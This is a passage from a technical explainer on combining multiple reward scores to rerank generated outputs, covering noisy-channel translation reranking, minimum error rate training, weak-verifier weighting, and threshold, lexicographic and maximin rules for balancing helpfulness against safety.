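Researchers used weighted sums in translation long before learned reward models became common. One of the main examples, noisy-channel reranking, starts from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

The channel model, $p(x \mid y)$, translates backward and measures how well a candidate accounts for the source sentence. The language model, $p(y)$, measures how natural the candidate is on its own. The denominator is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking, so in theory a system could add the two log-probabilities with equal weights.

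Trained models only approximate these probabilities, so practical systems also include the generator's own log-probability, add a term for length, and tune the weights. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, used this score:

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y) + \gamma \log p(y) + \eta\, |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate. *Facebook AI WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021) describes a later system with the same three probabilities and a length penalty.

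The length term offsets a form of double counting. The language model's log-probability favors short outputs just as the generator's does, so adding it strengthens that preference. The following invented scores compare a full translation with one that omits a phrase:

| Candidate | Generator | Channel | Language model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −8 | −9 | −40 | 10 |
| Phrase missing | −7 | −21 | −28 | 7 |

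The incomplete translation scores 1 point higher than the full one with the generator alone, and 13 points higher when the language model is added. The channel model reduces that lead by 12 points because the incomplete translation doesn't explain part of the source. With all three weights at 1, the incomplete translation still wins, −56 to −57. Adding a reward of more than 1/3 of a point per token makes the full translation win.

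Li and Jurafsky measured the effect of adding the terms one by one. For their basic English-to-German model, the length term raised BLEU from 13.2 to 13.6, the channel model raised it to 15.0, and the language model raised it to 15.4. Length had been one of the most useful features in older systems, but it had little effect here because the search had already restricted candidates to between 0.75 and 1.5 times the length of the source, so the candidates in the list varied little in length.

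The channel model and the language model work best together. Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, reranked German-to-English translations with these results:

| Rewards | BLEU, 5 candidates | BLEU, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Generator only | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Generator and channel model | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| Generator and language model | 40.0 | 40.7 |
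| All three | 40.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the channel model alone added 1.3 points and the language model alone added 1.5, but together they added 4.0. This is probably because a language model gives high scores to fluent sentences whether or not they match the source. The channel model penalises mismatches, so the system can give fluency more weight with less risk of choosing a fluent sentence that doesn't match the source.

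A change in a reward's spread also affected results when Yee and colleagues, in a separate experiment, used the three models to score unfinished translations during beam search. The generator's log-probability starts near zero and grows in magnitude with each token, while the channel model scores the whole source sentence from the beginning. When they did not divide the scores by length, the balance between the models shifted during the search, and BLEU fell from 41.0 to 40.0. They did not divide by length when reranking finished translations, because the candidates for each source were all about equally long.

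A good weight also depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Better Document-Level Machine Translation with Bayes' Rule*, Yu, Sartran and colleagues (2019) reranked Chinese-to-English translations of whole documents. With a strong language model, the best ratio of channel model weight to language model weight was 1:1, as Bayes' rule suggests. With a weak language model, it was about 2:1.

Their results also include a nearly redundant reward, the generator's log-probability. Adding it to the channel model and the language model raised BLEU only from 51.93 to 51.99. In theory those two models already determine it, so it should add little. The redundancy did no harm because Yu and colleagues tuned the weights for each combination, which can correct for double counting. With weights set by hand, the extra reward could have given the same information too much weight.

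### A penalty large enough to act as a rule

A weight can also be so large that one reward practically overrides the others. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a generator for a telephone-style system that recommends restaurants in San Francisco. Its input is a list of facts to convey, called slots, such as a restaurant's name, price range and area. The generator samples candidate sentences, and the system returns the one with the highest

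$$R = -\left(\text{cost}_1 + \text{cost}_2 + \text{cost}_3 + 100 \cdot \text{ERR}\right)$$

The first two costs measure how improbable the sentence is under a network that processes it forward and another that processes it backward. The third comes from a classifier that checks whether the sentence conveys the right content. ERR is the number of slots that are missing or redundant.

Each slot error adds a 100-point penalty. A candidate with fewer errors therefore wins unless its other penalties are more than 100 points higher, which should be rare for single sentences. In effect, the system favors the candidates with the fewest slot errors and uses the other penalties to break ties. A strict constraint against slot errors would give a different result only if every candidate contained an error or the other penalties differed by an extreme amount. If every candidate contained an error, a strict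 constraint would leave the system with nothing to return, while the slot-error penalty would still let it select one of the least faulty sentences.

With 20 candidates per input, the system made no slot errors on a test set with 1,848 slots. An older type of generator, based on counts of short word sequences, averaged 47.8 errors with the same penalty and number of candidates. A penalty cannot remove errors when every candidate has one. When Wen and colleagues had their system choose at random among the top five sentences for variety, it took around 50 candidates to eliminate errors, since the list then needed five error-free sentences instead of one.

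The number 100 has this effect only because ERR is a count. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015), which describes a second generator from the same year, divides the number of errors by the number of slots in the input and sets the weight to an unspecified "large value". With this definition and a weight of 100, one error would subtract 50 points from the score for an input with two slots but only 12.5 for an input with eight. A fluent sentence that left out one of eight slots could then beat a complete sentence that scored 15 points lower on the other terms.

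Such a large weight is reasonable for slot errors because a program can count most of them by matching words exactly. Giving a learned reward model the same weight would make the weighted sum behave like an argmax over that model alone, which tends to select candidates the model overrates. Exact matching can't check yes-or-no facts, such as whether a restaurant allows children, because no fixed word has to appear in the sentence. A candidate that gets such a fact wrong avoids the 100-point penalty, so any penalty has to come from the classifier, which has a weight of 1.

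## Setting the weights

The weight of 100 on slot errors was easy to choose, because any large number would have worked. Most rewards have no obvious weight, so developers fit the weights on a validation set. They generate a list of candidates for each validation input, score every candidate with every reward, and search for the weights that make the highest-scoring candidates best by some measure of quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) calls this tuned reranking. It uses four quality-estimation metrics and the generator's log-probability as rewards, and measures quality by comparing outputs with human reference translations. Only the validation set needs references, so a metric that requires them can still influence which candidates are chosen for new inputs, through the weights.

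### Minimum error rate training

The classic method for fitting the weights is minimum error rate training (MERT), from *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003). *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) still described it as the most widely used method in the field.

MERT moves the weights along one direction at a time. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights, $d$ the direction and $\gamma$ the distance moved. The weighted sum of a candidate with reward vector $r(x, y)$ is then

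$$(w_0 + \gamma d)^\top r(x, y) = \underbrace{w_0^\top r(x, y)}_{\text{intercept}} + \gamma\, \underbrace{d^\top r(x, y)}_{\text{slope}}$$

so each candidate's score is a straight line in $\gamma$. At any $\gamma$ the highest line wins, and the winning stretches together form the upper envelope. The winner for an input changes only where two lines on its envelope cross. Between crossing points every input keeps the same winner, so the validation metric is constant.

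Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, give an algorithm for finding the envelope of one candidate list:

1. Sort the lines by slope. If two have the same slope, keep the one with the higher intercept.
2. Take the lines in order and compute where each new line crosses the last one kept.
3. If that crossing comes before the point where the last line took the lead, the last line never wins. Drop it and compare the new line with the one before.
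4. Otherwise keep the new line and record the crossing point.

Sorting takes most of the time, since the later steps visit each line at most three times.

Here is a case with two inputs and three candidates each. The first reward has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of $\gamma$, so the first reward is the intercept and the second is the slope. The last column is the quality according to the validation metric:

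| Input | Candidate | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 1 | Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 80 |
| 1 | R | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90 |
| 2 | S | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70 |
| 2 | T | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 2 | U | 0.2 | 0.7 | 40 |

For the first input, Q overtakes P at $\gamma = (0.9 - 0.7)/(0.6 - 0.2) = 0.5$, and R overtakes Q at 2.5. For the second, T would overtake S at 2.0, but U overtakes T at 1.0, so T never leads and the algorithm drops it. U overtakes S at 1.5.

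Merging the crossing points of both inputs gives four intervals:

| γ | Winners | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | P and S | 65 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Q and S | 75 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Q and U | 60 |
| Above 2.5 | R and U | 65 |

The best values of $\gamma$ are those from 0.5 to 1.5. An oracle would choose R and T and average 90, but at every $\gamma$ either S or U scores higher than T, so the search can never select T.

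A program can update running totals at each crossing point rather than recompute the metric from scratch for each interval. The total quality here starts at 130 and changes by +20, −30 and +10 at the three crossing points. BLEU is not an average over sentences, so MERT keeps running totals of the matching word sequences and lengths and computes BLEU from those.

Candidates that the argmax never selects don't need a quality score. Dyer (2013), in *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring*, points out that this makes slow metrics practical, and mentions that Zaidan and Callison-Burch found even human judgements feasible. He also reports that Macherey and colleagues recommend taking the midpoint of the best interval, which is 1.0 here.

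### More than two rewards

With two rewards, one line search covers every ratio of positive weights. With three or more, the usual method is coordinate ascent, which adjusts one weight at a time to its best value while holding the others fixed, and stops when no single change helps. This can end at a poor solution, because changing two weights together may help when changing either alone does not.

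The standard remedy is to restart from several random points and keep the best result. Moore and Quirk (2008), in *Random Restarts in Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured its value on an English-to-French system with eight weights. They tuned on 2,000 sentences and tested on another 2,000:

| Starting points | Test BLEU | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31.12 | 3,894 |
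| 20, uniformly random | 32.02 | 12,690 |
| 20, by random walk | 32.13 | 8,458 |
| 20, by random walk, with pruning | 32.17 | 4,556 |

The random walk takes small steps away from the last solution and mostly avoids weights that give a much lower BLEU score. Pruning discards candidates that never ranked first during the first search. The differences among the last three rows are small, so most of the gain comes from restarting itself.

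Searching in other directions also helps. Macherey and colleagues added hundreds of random directions, each changing many weights at once, and gained 0.1 to 0.6 BLEU on test data. *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* (Cer, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) reports gains of 0.98 and 0.61 on two test sets from a randomised search.

In the first row of the table, fitting the weights took only 276 of the 3,894 seconds. Translating took most of the rest. In a statistical translation system, the weights guide the search for translations, so new weights produce new candidates. Developers have to translate the validation set again, add the new candidates to the old lists, and refit. Weights that suit the first short lists can work very badly in the full search. When Macherey and colleagues used lists of 50, BLEU on the validation set fell by more than 27 points after the first round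 and took several rounds to recover.

Reranking avoids this loop because the generator produces the same candidates whatever the weights are. The developer can set the weights using one stored set of candidate lists, as long as the sampling method and list length match those of the live system. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, had to refit their reranking weights repeatedly while adjusting the diversity of the candidates. Changing the list length can also matter, because long lists expose reward errors that rarely show up in short ones.

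### Substitutes for gradient descent

Most machine learning fits parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that improves the objective fastest. This fails here because the metric is flat between crossing points. At $\gamma = 0.2$ in the example, average quality is 65 and its derivative is zero, so gradient descent would leave $\gamma$ at 0.2 even though better weights start at 0.5. At the crossing points, the metric jumps and has no derivative.

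One substitute is to replace the argmax with soft best-of-N during fitting. For $n$ validation inputs, the objective becomes the expected quality of a random choice:

$$\bar{q}(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i} P_w(y)\, q(x_i, y), \qquad P_w(y) \propto e^{w^\top r(x_i, y)/\tau}$$

This function is smooth, and its derivative has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \bar{q}}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n \tau} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}_{P_w}(q, r_j)$$

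Gradient descent thus raises a reward's weight if, among the candidates currently likely to win, those that score higher on that reward are better. In the example, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the derivative is about 7.4 quality points per unit of weight, so the search moves toward the best interval.

The smooth objective can still have several peaks. According to Neubig and Watanabe, researchers therefore start with a high temperature, which smooths out the smaller peaks, and gradually lower it until the objective is close to the true metric.

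A related objective maximises the probability of the best candidate on each list. If each list has exactly one best candidate, the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. But the loss penalises choosing the second-best candidate as much as choosing the worst. Moore and Quirk note that Och got better translations from MERT than from an objective of this kind.

Pairwise ranking turns the problem into classification. For each pair of candidates on a list, the better one should have the higher weighted sum:

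$$w^\top \big[r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big] > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad q(x, y) > q(x, y')$$

Any linear classifier can fit such a rule. According to Neubig and Watanabe, Hopkins and May (2011) limited the number of pairs by drawing 5,000 at random for each sentence and keeping the 50 with the largest differences in quality. Linear regression can instead fit differences in the weighted sum to differences in quality, and it has a direct solution.

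Pairwise ranking counts mistakes anywhere on the list, even though reranking uses only the winner. In the example, weights above 2.5 order four of the six pairs correctly, more than any other weights, but the winners' average quality is only 65. Weights in the best interval, where the winners average 75, order at most three pairs correctly.

A simple way to set the weights is to try many combinations and keep the best. If the developer stores each candidate's reward scores, testing new weights doesn't require running the generator or the reward models again. With 1,000 inputs, 200 candidates per input and five rewards, there are a million scores to store, and testing each new set of weights takes about a million multiplications.

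A grid with 20 values per weight, with one weight fixed at 1, needs 400 tests for three rewards, 160,000 for five, and 512 billion for ten. Developers with many rewards therefore sample weights at random or use a line search. Even a fine grid can miss a narrow interval of weight values that a line search would find.

### Overfitting the validation set and the metric

An exact search finds the weights that score best on the validation set, even if they do so by luck. If the top-ranked candidate changes three times per input along a line of weights, 1,000 inputs produce 3,000 crossing points. Neighbouring intervals between these points usually differ in the output for just one input, so the interval with the highest validation score may be narrow and score highest only because of a few lucky outputs.

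The risk grows with the number of weights. *Stabilizing Minimum Error Rate Training* (Foster and Kuhn, 2009) describes MERT as sensitive to small changes in the system, particularly when it has many features (the older name for the scores in the sum). Neubig and Watanabe describe several remedies. Cer and colleagues consider an interval's neighbours when deciding whether to choose it, which avoids isolated spikes. Other researchers run the procedure several times and report the mean and standard deviation, so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for an improvement. Macherey and colleagues limit the range of each weight, or add a small bonus for leaving it at zero or at its starting value.

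The validation set must also be separate from the data that trained the reward models. A reward model that has memorised its training examples is more reliable on them than on new inputs, so fitting the weights on those examples would give it too much weight.

Weights can also overfit the metric. He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, tuned a Chinese-to-English system separately on three metrics. One was TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. Another was METEOR, which matches individual words and also gives credit for covering more of the reference. The table shows the scores on test data and the length of the outputs relative to the references:

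| Tuned on | BLEU | METEOR | TER | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 20.1 | 45.5 | 69.6 | 102% |
| METEOR | 17.7 | 46.4 | 82.0 | 121% |
| TER | 18.5 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 77% |

Tuning on a metric gave the best score on that metric, but tuning on METEOR made the translations much too long and tuning on TER made them much too short. In an example of TER's bias from He and Way, the reference is "The house is small". The output "That is a small house" has a TER of 0.75, while the fragment "The house" gets a better score, 0.5, because it needs only two insertions. A reranker with the same bias would do less damage if all its candidates were about the right length.

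When He and Way had only one reference per sentence, tuning on METEOR could produce a higher BLEU score than tuning on BLEU. For English to French, tuning on METEOR gave a test BLEU of 25.1, and tuning on BLEU gave 24.3. On the validation set, the scores were 30.6 and 30.2. Overfitting can't explain the validation result, because the search on BLEU evidently missed weights that gave a higher validation BLEU.

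He and Way also tried tuning on BLEU while rejecting any change that made TER worse. This gave the highest BLEU score, 33.9, and outputs of about the right length for French to English with one reference. It gave no improvement over tuning on BLEU alone for Chinese to English with several references. Combining metrics therefore does not reliably help, and developers still need to judge the final outputs with human ratings or a metric not used for tuning.

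### Weights from human choices

References aren't necessary if people can say which of two outputs they prefer. Suppose each output already has scores for several attributes, such as accuracy and fluency. The Bradley-Terry model can then take the weighted sum as its reward:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j \big[r_j(x, y_a) - r_j(x, y_b)\big]\Big)$$

The weights can be fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs by logistic regression on the differences in scores. If the fitted weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for fluency, an output that scores one point higher on accuracy and one point lower on fluency than another should win 62% of comparisons between them.

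Fitting a few weights takes far less data than training a reward model. In this example, 400 comparisons between outputs that differ by one point on each attribute would give each weight a standard error of about 0.12. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. The regression also corrects for double counting, because it splits the weight between two fluency scores that carry the same information.

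The weights reflect only the comparisons people made, so if those were between ordinary samples, the weights may not suit the extreme candidates that win when the list is long. If the comparisons also include some winners from earlier rounds of reranking, the regression has data on such candidates.

### Weights from agreement among scorers

Without references or human choices, the scorers' agreement with one another can still show which of them are reliable. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies this idea, known as weak supervision, in a system called Weaver, whose scorers are verifiers that judge whether an answer is right. The model assumes that each verifier either accepts or rejects an answer and has two unknown accuracies. The true positive rate $t_k$ is the chance that verifier $k$ accepts a right answer, and the true negative rate $f_k$ is the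 chance that it rejects a wrong one.

With $m$ verifiers there are $2^m$ possible patterns of verdicts, or 1,024 for ten verifiers, and estimating the probability of each would take a lot of data. Weaver's model avoids this by assuming conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is right, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The model then needs only two accuracies per verifier, one on right answers and one on wrong answers, or 20 for ten verifiers.

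Under this assumption, Bayes' rule leads back to a weighted sum. Let $s_k$ be 1 if verifier $k$ accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The log-odds that the answer is right are then

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k \log \frac{t_k\, f_k}{(1 - t_k)(1 - f_k)}$$

where the constant is the same for all candidates if each answer has the same prior chance of being right. A verifier with both rates at 90% gets a weight of 4.39, and one with both at 70% gets 1.69. The better verifier therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. A verifier that guesses at random gets zero.

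A simple case shows how agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose verifier $k$ is right with probability $a_k$ on right and wrong answers alike. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2 g_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Three verifiers give three such equations, and solving them for the first accuracy gives

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12} - 1)(2g_{13} - 1)}{2g_{23} - 1}$$

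If the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the right side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. This gives the first verifier an accuracy of 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others, all without any labelled answers. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would also satisfy the equations, so the method must assume that most verifiers are better than chance.

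The formula can misjudge accuracy when the independence assumption fails. Suppose the second and third verifiers are both 70% accurate but nearly identical, agreeing with each other 95% of the time and with the 90%-accurate verifier 66% of the time. The formula then estimates the accuracy of the two near-copies at 97% and that of the best verifier at 67%. Language models that share training data or a bias toward long answers could cause a milder version of this error.

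Weaver filters out low-quality verifiers, and one version also groups problems by difficulty. Filtering removes verifiers that add mostly noise, but it doesn't remove errors that the good ones share. Grouping helps if a verifier is reliable on easy problems and close to guessing on hard ones, since a single pair of accuracies can't describe its performance on both.

### Weights that depend on the input or the user

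Inputs that differ in difficulty or purpose may need different weights. For example, accuracy may matter more in a contract and fluency more in an advertisement. The simplest approach is to sort the validation inputs into groups and fit separate weights for each group, but fitting on fewer inputs increases the risk of overfitting.

A small network can instead compute the weights $w(x)$ from the input $x$. Developers can train it with the softmax objective, replacing $w$ with $w(x)$. Li and colleagues used a similar method to set the strength of the diversity penalty in beam search. They trained a network with reinforcement learning to choose a value for each input, using the BLEU score of the final output as the reward. On dialogue replies with reranking, this raised BLEU from 2.21 with a fixed setting to 2.32, but the gains were 0.04 and 0.02 on test sets of only short and only long replies,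 respectively. Each trial required generating a new list. Learning reward weights would take less computation, because a stored list already contains the result of every possible choice of weights.

Users can also set the weights themselves, for example with a slider between accuracy and fluency. If the system keeps the candidates and their scores, it can update the output at once, without running any model. For two rewards, the line search gives every possible winner and the exact slider positions where the output changes. These positions are usually few, even with many candidates, so most slider movements would not change the output.

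Evenly spaced slider positions would also have uneven effects on the average rewards, a problem that Jiang and colleagues address by measuring distance along the curve of achievable trade-offs. If $\Phi(w)$ is the fraction of the curve's length covered by the time the weight reaches $w$, they choose

$$w_n = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n}{N}\right), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

where $N$ is the number of steps along the curve. They designed the method for training models, and their guarantees assume a smooth trade-off, which a finite list doesn't have. But a developer can use the same idea to set a slider's default positions: compute the average rewards between successive crossing points on a stored validation set, add up the distances between them, and place the positions at equal fractions of the total. The two rewards need comparable scales first, or the one with the larger numbers will determine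 most of the distance.

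## Combining rewards without a fixed weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on another. For some qualities that is wrong, since good writing doesn't make a dangerous answer acceptable. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that several slightly positive rewards can hide one that is critically low, and that a further rise in a satisfactory reward counts as much as a rise in an unacceptable one. Both problems apply to reranking as well as to training.

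Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the generator returns five answers. Two classifiers estimate the probability that a person would find each answer helpful enough and safe enough. The scores are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Lower score | Product | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
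| Plan with warnings | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| Vague plan | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| Brief advice | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.0 |

With equal weights the full plan wins, although it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The plan with warnings wins if helpfulness gets between 36% and 42% of the weight, and the refusal wins if helpfulness gets less. The brief advice is Pareto-optimal but unsupported, which means that no weights select it.

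### Filtering by a threshold

One way to enforce a minimum standard is to discard every candidate that falls below it and rank the rest by another reward:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} r_1(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_j(x, y) \ge \theta_j \;\text{ for } j = 2, \dots, J$$

With a safety threshold of 0.6, only the brief advice and the refusal remain, and the brief advice wins because it scores higher on helpfulness. With a threshold of 0.5, the plan with warnings wins instead.

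Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, combined a filter with a weighted sum. As *LaMDA* (2022) explains, its developers fine-tuned the model to predict crowdworkers' ratings of its replies, so the same network generated and scored them. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold, then returned the one with the highest

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

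A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context, and specific if it would not fit many other contexts. Ranking by sensibleness alone would favor dull replies. A bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scores 70% on sensibleness.

The developers tripled the weight of sensibleness because this worked well on all their metrics. The extra weight can change the ranking only when the predictions are uncertain. In the training labels, a reply could be specific only if it was sensible, and interesting only if it was specific, so perfectly certain predictions would give totals of 0, 3, 4 or 5, in the same order as with equal weights. Suppose instead that a dull reply has probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.3 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, and a livelier one has 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The dull reply wins by 3.25 to 3.20 with the tripled weight, but loses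 by 1.80 to 1.35 with equal weights.

LaMDA's safety and quality improved, but the developers had also fine-tuned it on dialogue that the same scorers had selected, so the results don't isolate the effect of filtering at generation time.

A filter can reject every candidate. If 10% of outputs pass, a list of 16 has no passing candidate 19% of the time. The system then has to generate more candidates, return a prepared reply or return the safest candidate in the list.

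Ranking the outputs that pass the filter can also favor the filter's mistakes. Suppose half of all outputs are unsafe, and the filter accepts every safe output and 5% of the unsafe ones. An output picked at random from those that pass is unsafe about 5% of the time. But if unsafe outputs always score higher on helpfulness, the system returns an unsafe output whenever at least one passes the filter. This happens for 33% of lists of 16 outputs and 92% of lists of 100.

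*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) defends thresholds with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue a main goal and meet other goals only well enough. In a test, replies from a 7-billion-parameter model had harmlessness scores from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. The paper concludes that raising the score beyond such a threshold is unnecessary.

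The SITAlign method applies thresholds during generation instead of filtering finished outputs. At each token, it maximises the main reward while requiring the expected value of every other reward to reach its threshold. The solution has the form of a weighted sum whose weights change as the text develops. A secondary reward gets a weight of zero when its expected value exceeds its threshold, and a positive weight when the threshold restricts the choice. SITAlign beat an earlier decoding method for several rewards by 22.3% in GPT-4's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, while meeting the harmlessness threshold. Because the thresholds apply to expected values, an individual output can still fall below them.

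### Why thresholds need comparable scores

A threshold of −12 sets the same standard for every prompt only if scores are comparable across prompts. LaMDA's safety scores should be comparable, because they are probabilities learned from labels on individual replies. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons may not be, because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The same threshold can then be lenient for one prompt and strict for another, and an average over prompts, such as 90% harmless, can hide this.

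Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve the problem by comparing each output with a reference output for the same prompt:

$$r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0$$

Both scores contain the same constant, so it cancels. For harmlessness, the reference was a canned reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for that prompt, learned from 64 samples per prompt. When the reference was instead zero for every prompt, training on the transformed reward gave worse results than training on the raw reward.

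The type of reference matters for a safety filter. If the generator produces only dangerous answers to some prompt, 15% of them will still score above the 85th percentile. Comparing answers to a canned refusal sets a standard that doesn't depend on the generator's other answers.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, remove the constants by replacing each score with the candidate's average predicted win rate against the rest of the list:

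$$\tilde{r}(x, y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big)$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92, and so do scores of 11, 12 and 14. This rescaling puts different rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1, but the values are relative to the current list, so they can't show whether the whole list is bad.

The constants may also be small in practice. Meta's paper on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that reward models trained on comparisons agreed well with human ratings of individual answers. Developers can check this agreement for their own reward model before setting a threshold.

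### Strict priorities and switches

Lexicographic order ranks candidates by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. With two rewards,

$$\mathcal{Y}_1 = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} : r_1(x, y) = \max_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} r_1(x, y') \,\}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_1} r_2(x, y)$$

With safety first, this rule returns the refusal, and with helpfulness first, it returns the full plan. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, so the second reward usually has no influence. The rule makes sense when the main reward is coarse, such as a count of errors or a pass-or-fail test. The 100-point penalty for slot errors in the restaurant system had nearly the same effect as this rule.

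Rounding a continuous score creates ties. If a system rounds safety to "pass" or "fail" at 0.6, lexicographic order works like the threshold filter as long as some candidate passes. If all the candidates fail, it returns the most helpful one, which may also be the least safe.

Llama 2 used a switch between two rewards. Its developers trained separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$, partly because the two goals conflict. They then defined

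$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers with safety scores below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Tagging risky prompts helps with the unsafe answers it missed, because the safety score then determines the ranking even when it is above 0.15.

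Meta defined this formula for reinforcement learning, after a further rescaling. In reranking, it would have odd effects. All five answers to the wasp question score above 0.15 on safety, so the full plan would win on helpfulness alone if the question had no tag, while the refusal would win if it had one. The formula also compares safety scores directly with helpfulness scores. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.05 gets a total of 0.14 if its safety is 0.14, but only 0.05 if its safety is 0.16, so a reranker could prefer the less safe of two equally helpful answers. Subtracting a large constant from every safety score below the threshold would prevent this.

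### The lowest reward

The maximin rule judges each candidate by its weakest quality:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \min_{j} r_j(x, y)$$

Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum reward returns the brief advice, whose lower score is 0.64. The formula is the same as the minimum over an ensemble of reward models, but here the rewards measure different qualities, so a low score indicates a weakness in the output rather than doubt about a single quality.

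The rewards must share a meaningful scale. Adding 0.5 to every safety score would make helpfulness the lower score for most answers, and the full plan would win. The rule also ignores everything except the lowest score, so it treats an answer scoring 0.64 and 0.64 as equal to one scoring 0.64 and 0.99. Breaking such ties by the sum of the scores ensures the winner is Pareto-optimal.

Errors in the scores also affect the minimum more than the average. Suppose a candidate is equally good on five qualities and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the five scores then has a standard deviation of 0.45, while the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67 and is 1.16 too low on average. As developers add more rewards, a good candidate becomes more likely to lose because of one mistakenly low score.

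Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, build on the fact that the lowest reward is also the lowest possible weighted average:

$$\min_j r_j = \min_{w} \sum_j w_j r_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The least favorable weights put everything on the weakest reward. In their main setting, the method writes an answer in blocks:

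1. Generate 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. For each reward, use a trained network to predict the final score of an answer that continues this way.
3. Start with equal weights and shift them step by step toward the rewards that the continuations satisfy least.
4. Keep the continuation with the highest weighted sum, and repeat.

If one block covers the whole answer, this becomes reranking with new weights for every list. It differs from the maximin rule because the weights in step 3 depend on average rewards across possible choices. Returning the plan with warnings 74% of the time and the refusal 26% of the time would average 0.66 on both helpfulness and safety. That is slightly better than the brief advice, although each of those two answers scores lower than the brief advice on one of the rewards. No weighted sum can select the brief advice, so step 4 can't either.

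Son and colleagues tested the method with a 2-billion-parameter model and two rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a win when the lower of an answer's two scores beat the lower of an ordinary sample's two scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. That 1.5-point gap could be chance, given that their main tests used 1,024 prompts. With the reward models as judges, the method's lead over other approaches reached 20% in some comparisons. In a separate test with up to ten rewards, the lowest reward fell as the number of rewards grew, for both their method and equal weights.

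### Adding rewards after a log-sigmoid

A softer way to require every quality is to transform the rewards before adding them, so that gains matter less once a score is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use

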